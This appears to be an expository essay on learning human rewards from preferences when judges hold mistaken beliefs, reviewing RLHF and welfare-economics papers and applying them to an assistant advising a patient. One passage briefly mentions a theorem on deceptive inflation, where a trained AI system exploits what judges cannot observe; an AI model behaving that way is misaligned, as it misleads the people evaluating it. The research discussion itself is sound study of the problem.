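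Knowing people's beliefs is not always enough to infer their rewards, because their comparisons cannot show how they value outcomes that look the same to them. Suppose patients see only whether the assistant booked the treatment, and they give success a 70% chance and failure a 30% chance. Rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure give booking a score of 0.7. Rewards of −2 for success and 7 for failure give the same score, since 0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × 7 = 0.7, so the comparisons would also fit a patient who wanted the treatment to fail.

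Lang and colleagues prove that without this kind of ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values. The limit on errors in the learned values grows with the size of the rewards.

People probably don't form probabilities for every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré instead assume that they judge outputs by a limited number of features. A judge's score is the sum of the features' rewards, each multiplied by how strongly the judge believes the feature is present. For example, a child called Alice gives −3 to a story that contains rule-breaking and a moral lesson, each at strength 1. Her scores for three more stories provide enough equations to find all four rewards:

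- −2 for rule-breaking
- 2 for non-linear storytelling
- 1 for scariness
- −1 for moral lessons.

The judge does not have to be right about every output. In another example, a reviewer scores four pieces of code, overlooks a security flaw in one and sees none in the others. The scores would also fit a reviewer who liked security flaws. Adding a piece of code with a flaw that the reviewer notices solves the problem, even if the reviewer still misses the first flaw, but the developer has to know which flaw the reviewer missed.

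The developer's model of the judge can also be inexact, as long as it can reproduce every combination of true values and judge's scores that the correct model allows. If it can, and the scores leave no ambiguity, any rewards that fit the scores will give the right values. Suppose a patient thinks only about success and failure, but the developer's model divides failure into infection, relapse and a second operation. The model still works if its three weights add up to the patient's weight for failure, because the developer can give all three the same reward. However, the model has more unknowns, so the developer may need more varied judgments.

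These results assume that rewards add up across features. Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from the internal activity of a capable language model and simulating the judge's beliefs by prompting the model to think like a typical evaluator. They did not test this proposal, and they call the simulation of beliefs its most speculative part.

### What the judge thinks the system can do

A judge who sees everything in a clip may still have to guess how well the system would act after the clip ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, imagine a car that can take a short road beside a cliff or a longer, safer one. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. But if the judge prefers that road and the trained car drives imperfectly, it may drive off the cliff.

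In their model, the judge rates each action a in a state s by its advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the long-run value of taking the action, and V is the long-run value of behaving as usual from that state. Both depend on how the judge imagines the system will behave afterwards. The judge adds up the advantages in each clip, discounting later ones, and the totals go into the softmax formula. An earlier version of this model assumed that judges imagine perfect behaviour.

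Dandekar and colleagues argue that judges should instead hold the beliefs that lead to the best policy the system can learn from the available clips. If a judge's value for one action in one state differs from this ideal by δ, the trained system loses at most

δ / (1 − β)

where β is the discount factor. With β = 0.9, an error of 0.1 costs at most 1. That limit allows for a system that spends all its time in the misjudged state. If it spends only 5% of its discounted time there, the limit falls to 0.05.

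The proof assumes that the judge makes no random errors, that each clip shows a single step, and that the system follows every preference. It also assumes that the system stores a separate action for each state, which excludes neural networks, where a change in one state can affect behaviour in others. A second version allows the judge to make random errors. Dandekar and colleagues extend the bound to several mistakes by using the largest δ, but this seems to work only if the judge misjudges at most one action per state. A judge who overrates one action by 0.1 and underrates another in the same state by 0.1 can reverse a true difference of almost 0.2.

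Researchers tested whether mistaken beliefs affect real preferences by asking people to compare 15 pairs of clips from a driving simulator. Every clip showed legal driving, but one car in each pair saved time and the other drove more cautiously. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither video. People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than those who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video.

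The videos probably changed what people believed about the car. GPT-4 rated their written comments about its skills lower after the crash video. But the crash may also have made people more worried about driving in general. The analysis included only 138 of the 259 participants, 46 in each group, and only answers given with extreme confidence. The videos might have affected which answers people felt confident about, so the groups may not have been fully comparable.

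Dandekar and colleagues also simulated judges to see whether assuming a perfect agent does any harm. An agent crossed a 7-by-7 grid with a goal and two cliffs, and took random actions at some fixed rate. The judge assumed a rate that could be wrong. The table gives the average return after training:

| Rate the judge assumed | Agent's actual rate: 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
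| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was when the agent acted randomly at a rate of 0.1, where a judge who wrongly assumed the agent was perfect did better than an accurate one. At 0.3, accurate beliefs had only a small advantage, and the confidence intervals overlap. Assuming a perfect agent clearly worsened the result only when the agent acted randomly half the time.

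### When the learning system has the mistaken beliefs

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies mistakes by the learning system rather than the judge. The system cannot see the true state of the world, so it estimates the state with an imperfect model, while the judge's choices follow the exact beliefs.

The error in the learned reward is provably at most the sum of two parts. The first shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. The second depends on the system's average belief error, ε, and is roughly proportional to √ε when ε is small. Collecting more comparisons does not directly reduce the second part. To halve it, the developer would have to reduce ε to about a quarter of its value.

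The result assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the softmax formula is correct and that mistakes about the hidden state fade quickly enough. A permanent cure would violate the last condition, because a cured patient and an uncured one would never reach the same state again. Zolnouri and Cayci don't prove a similar bound for the case where the judge has the mistaken beliefs, but one might hold, since the judge and the system would again be evaluating different features.

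### Judges with incoherent beliefs

All four papers are about beliefs that are false or incomplete, not incoherent. Lang and colleagues require the judge's probabilities to add up to 1. Dandekar and colleagues give the judge one well-defined expectation of what the system will do, and Zolnouri and Cayci update beliefs by Bayes' rule. Lang and Forré's feature strengths don't have to be probabilities, but the judges in their examples misread outputs rather than contradict themselves.

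Some of the results would still hold for an incoherent judge who attaches a single value to each output. The theorem about deceptive inflation and overjustification needs only that value, because its proof is subtraction. But which of the two problems we see can depend on where we set zero on the reward scale, which is arbitrary. Suppose a treatment succeeds 60% of the time and a patient weights success by 0.7 and failure by 0.5. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the patient values the treatment at 0.7, but its expected value is 0.6, so the patient overestimates it. If success is instead worth 0 and failure −1, the patient values it at −0.5, but its expected value is −0.4, so the patient underestimates it.

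Dandekar and colleagues' bound also requires only that each action have a single value. The bound fails if that value changes with how the action is described, because the judge might then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no system could satisfy all three preferences. Zolnouri and Cayci's analysis of how belief errors build up would not apply to incoherent beliefs, since it relies on Bayes' rule.

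Lang and Forré's method can handle incoherent weights if the developer knows them and the judge gives numerical scores. Comparisons reveal only differences between scores, so the method then needs the weights to have the same total for every output. The patient's weights add up to 1.2 for the uncertain treatment but to 1 for their present condition. Suppose they also compare both with a second treatment that has an agreed 60% chance of success. Two sets of rewards would then fit the same comparisons:

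| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for success | 1 | 1.5 |
| Reward for failure | 0 | −0.5 |
| Score of the uncertain treatment | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Score of the second treatment | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Score of the present condition | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| u, with failure at 0 and success at 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The second set has a different value of u, but every score is 0.1 higher, so the differences between scores are the same. If the weights for the uncertain treatment also added up to 1, these comparisons would determine u.

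None of the four papers measures whether real judges are incoherent. Dandekar and colleagues asked people for preferences and comments, not probabilities. To measure this, a developer could ask judges for the chance that an answer is correct and, separately, for the chance that it contains a mistake. The judges would have to be real people, since GPT-5's simulated answers to the election survey were far more coherent than the participants' answers.

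## How should an assistant act on preferences inferred this way?

A doctor, adviser or AI system acting for a patient should usually infer the patient's utilities from their past choices, but take the chance of success from the best evidence. An analyst needs the probability the patient acted on, however mistaken, to explain why they refused a treatment, but an assistant deciding what would be best for the patient now needs the probability that the treatment will work.

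If an assistant used the same probability to infer patients' preferences and to choose for them, the inference would be pointless. For patients who refuse 70% of the time, with σ at 0.1, u (the utility of their present condition) is always 0.085 above their decision weight, so an assistant that chose using that weight would always conclude that they should decline. But an assistant that knew the treatment works 80% of the time would recommend it if the weight was between 0.5 and 0.7, because u would then be between 0.585 and 0.785.

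*Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* (Rees-Jones, 2024) describes a growing number of studies that model people's welfare separately from the mistaken beliefs and other forces behind their unwise decisions. Economists disagree about how far to trust such models when they conflict with people's choices.

### Keeping the utilities and replacing the beliefs

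Köszegi and Rabin, who infer beliefs from bets, argue that people's behaviour can reveal what they want even when it fails to get it for them. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, give an example in which someone is better off with smaller prizes. After three heads in a row, a person who believes that tails is due can choose between two bets on the next flip of a fair coin:

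- $120 for heads and $90 for tails, worth $105 on average
- $85 for heads and $120 for tails, worth $102.50 on average.

They choose the bet worth $102.50. Suppose they could bet on a new coin instead, with the smaller prize in each bet reduced by $1. With no earlier flips to mislead them, they would choose the bet that pays $120 for heads and $89 for tails, which is worth $104.50. The new coin would leave them $2 better off on average, but if they could choose between the coins, they might still pick the old one.

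An assistant that takes this approach can advise on treatments the patient has never considered, because it needs only u and the new chance of success. But it also needs a correct account of the beliefs behind the earlier choices. In a 2016 paper, Bernheim objects that Köszegi and Rabin's method does not work when nobody knows the objective probabilities, as in much of economics.

### Letting the person choose again

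*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a way to judge what is better for people without inferring their utilities. Under its test, x is better than y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. Bernheim and Rangel first discard choices that people made while misunderstanding their options. For example, suppose someone chooses x after hearing both options described, but chooses y when part of the description is in writing and the room is too dark to read it. We should then rely on the choice of x.

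In their view, a choice is a mistake only if the person misunderstood the options and chooses differently when they understand them. A misunderstanding alone isn't enough, because people can make the right choice for the wrong reason. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look the wrong way and step in front of traffic. Anyone who pulls them back can be confident that they would have waited if they had seen the traffic coming.

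Bernheim applies this idea to a student who would pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if she passes a physics test. She remembers passing 70% of her earlier science tests, but she actually passed 90%. When reminded of this, she would pay $80. An adviser can use the $80 without working out how likely she thinks she is to pass or how much she values money. If she had turned down the ticket at $70, the mistake would have cost her $10.

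The patient's reports of 70% and 50% show that they misjudged something, but not that they were wrong to refuse. The assistant could explain the evidence, check that the patient understands it, and offer the treatment again. If the patient accepts, the refusal was a mistake. If they refuse again, the assistant should respect that. A patient who understands both descriptions might also accept when the doctor says the treatment has a 65% chance of success but refuse when the doctor says it has a 35% chance of failure. Bernheim would then say that we can't tell which option is better for them.

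This approach is better when the patient is available, because it doesn't depend on σ or on a theory of how the two reports became a decision weight. It is less useful when the patient is unconscious, since discarding the refusal may leave no choices from which to infer preferences. For people whose choices are nearly all suspect, such as some people with dementia, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people who understand their options.

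### Acting only when every reasonable belief agrees

Sometimes nobody knows the true probabilities. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, discuss a bet between two economists about whether a pillow had a natural filling. One thought there was a 90% chance that it did, and the other thought 10%. The loser would pay the winner $100, and the winner would pay $50 to replace the pillow, which they had to cut open to settle the bet. Each expected to gain $35. Together they were certain to lose $50, so an observer can object to the bet without knowing what was in the pillow.

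Brunnermeier and colleagues generalise this into a rule that a planner should approve or reject an outcome only if the verdict is the same under every reasonable belief. Reasonable beliefs normally include everyone's own beliefs and all weighted averages of them, though a planner with better evidence can change the set. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise against intervening when reasonable beliefs lead to different verdicts. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) examines which belief a planner should select when people's own beliefs may be distorted.

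The rule is for groups whose members disagree, and Brunnermeier and colleagues say it is not designed to identify one person's mistakes. They mention the economist Bewley's similar rule for individuals, under which a person with several possible beliefs leaves the status quo only for an option that is better under all of them. Suppose reasonable estimates of the treatment's chance of success run from 50% to 70%. If u is 0.6, the treatment is better at 70% but worse at 50%, so the patient would stay untreated. This caution makes sense for a government deciding whether to restrict a market, but it is harder to defend for a patient, because staying ill can also do harm.

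### Objections to acting on inferred utilities

The most common objection is that correcting people's beliefs for them is paternalistic. Köszegi and Rabin reply that the utilities come from the person's own behaviour, so the conclusions respect the person's values even when they conflict with the person's choices. This is a good answer to the worry that economists will impose their own values, but it doesn't show that an assistant may overrule a refusal.

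Köszegi and Rabin themselves point out that choices can't show how people would feel about having an outcome imposed on them. If being treated against their will would lower a patient's utility by 0.05, a treatment with an 80% chance of success would be worth only 0.75 to them, and it would be the wrong choice for any such patient whose u is higher than that. An assistant that only gives advice avoids this loss.

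Another objection is that the inferred utilities may be wrong. Köszegi and Rabin imagine a woman who plans to give birth without an anaesthetic but asks for one during labour. Her later choice is the better guide to what is good for her if she had underestimated the pain, but her earlier choice is the better guide if she lost self-control. They suggest looking for other behaviour that would distinguish the two explanations.

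Some errors of this kind are harmless. If the patient refused partly because they dread needles, the analyst would wrongly include that dread in u. But it counts against the treatment by the same amount whatever the chance of success, so the advice would not change. Mistakes about the decision weight matter more. If the patient acted on a vague impression with a decision weight of only 0.3, u is 0.385, and even a treatment with a 40% chance of success would be slightly better than their present condition.

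Some people also care about the beliefs themselves. A patient may be happier believing that a cure is likely, whether or not it is. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, explain why choices may not reveal such feelings. Let h(q) be a person's happiness when they think an event has probability q. Their decision to find out the truth or not shows only whether h(q) is lower or higher than

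q × h(1) + (1 − q) × h(0)

Adding the same multiple of q to h raises both sides equally, so these decisions can't show whether the person is happier when they think the event is more likely. Even offering information can do harm. Someone might be happier without the option of learning when they will die, but be unable to resist finding out if offered the chance.

Bernheim and Rangel can include some of these feelings by treating when a person learns something as part of the outcome. That helps if the patient can choose whether to hear the odds, but not with unwelcome curiosity. An assistant can use better probabilities in its own calculations without telling the patient, but a patient who doesn't know the odds can't make an informed choice. The assistant could first ask how much the patient wants to know.

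### When the assistant should ask

Suppose the assistant has good evidence about the treatment and accepts that u is between 0.585 and 0.785. The treatment's value is its chance of success, as before.

| Chance of success | Value of treatment minus u | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.385 to −0.185 | Declining |
| 65% | −0.135 to 0.065 | Depends on u |
| 80% | 0.015 to 0.215 | Treatment |

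At 40% or 80%, the assistant can make a recommendation without knowing u more precisely. The recommendation at 40% is safer because it holds for any amount of noise. Patients who usually refuse must have a u above their decision weight, which was at least 0.5. The recommendation at 80% depends on σ. If σ is really 0.2, u is between 0.669 and 0.869, and treatment may be the wrong choice.

At 65%, the assistant should ask. If every u in the range is equally likely, the average is 0.685, so without more information the assistant would recommend declining. But there is a 32.5% chance that u is below 0.65, in which case treatment is better by 0.0325 on average. Learning u would therefore be worth about 0.011, or 1.1% of the difference between a cure and a failed treatment. That easily justifies a short conversation about a serious illness, but perhaps not an interruption over a minor purchase.

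The best question depends on whether the assistant wants to measure u or only to make this decision. If the patient answers without error, these are the results:

| Question | Remaining range for u | Does it settle the decision at 65%? |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is the treatment to work? | 0.585 to 0.785 | No |
| Would you accept an agreed 68.5% chance? | 0.585 to 0.685 if yes, 0.685 to 0.785 if no | Only if the answer is no |
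| Would you accept an agreed 65% chance? | 0.585 to 0.65 if yes, 0.65 to 0.785 if no | Yes |
| What is the lowest chance you would accept? | A single value | Yes |

Asking for the lowest acceptable chance narrows the range most. Even if the patient rounds to the nearest 10%, an answer of "70%" would put u between 0.65 and 0.75. But Kőszegi and Rabin note that people often rank gambles differently when they choose between them than when they price them, and naming a lowest acceptable chance may cause similar problems. The assistant should therefore check the answer by asking whether the patient would accept a 65% chance.

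The noisy-rational model gives little weight to a single answer. With σ at 0.1, a patient whose u is 0.70 would accept a 65% chance 38% of the time. One acceptance would lower the average estimate of u from 0.685 to about 0.667, still above 0.65, so an assistant that relied on the model would recommend declining even after the patient had said yes. Bernheim and Rangel would follow the patient's answer if the patient understood the odds. That seems right, because what the model treats as noise may include reasons the analyst doesn't know about. If the treatment is irreversible, the assistant could ask again another day.

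### When nobody can answer

If the patient is unconscious and the treatment has a 65% chance of success, the assistant needs a rule for acting without knowing u. It could choose the option with the highest average value, the best worst case, or the smallest maximum regret. The maximum regret is 0.785 − 0.65 = 0.135 for treatment, if u is at the top of its range, and 0.65 − 0.585 = 0.065 for declining, if u is at the bottom.

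| Option | Average value | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.135 |
| Declining | 0.685 | 0.585 | 0.065 |

Averaging and minimising regret both favour declining, while the worst-case rule favours treatment. The worst-case result is hard to trust because it depends on where we put the zero point. If the patient's present condition is worth 0 instead of u, declining is always worth 0 and treatment is worth between −0.135 and 0.065, so declining has the better worst case. The other two rules use only the difference between the options, so moving the zero point does not affect them.

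To average, the assistant must assign a probability to each value of u. If only the two ends of the range were possible, treatment would have the higher average value only when the probability that u is 0.585 was above 67.5%. The regret rule doesn't need these probabilities, but it can give a lot of weight to an unlikely value at one end of the range. When all values are equally likely, both rules recommend treatment only if its chance of success is above 68.5%.

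All three rules assume that the assistant must decide now. If the patient will wake up tomorrow and the treatment can wait, the assistant should wait and ask.
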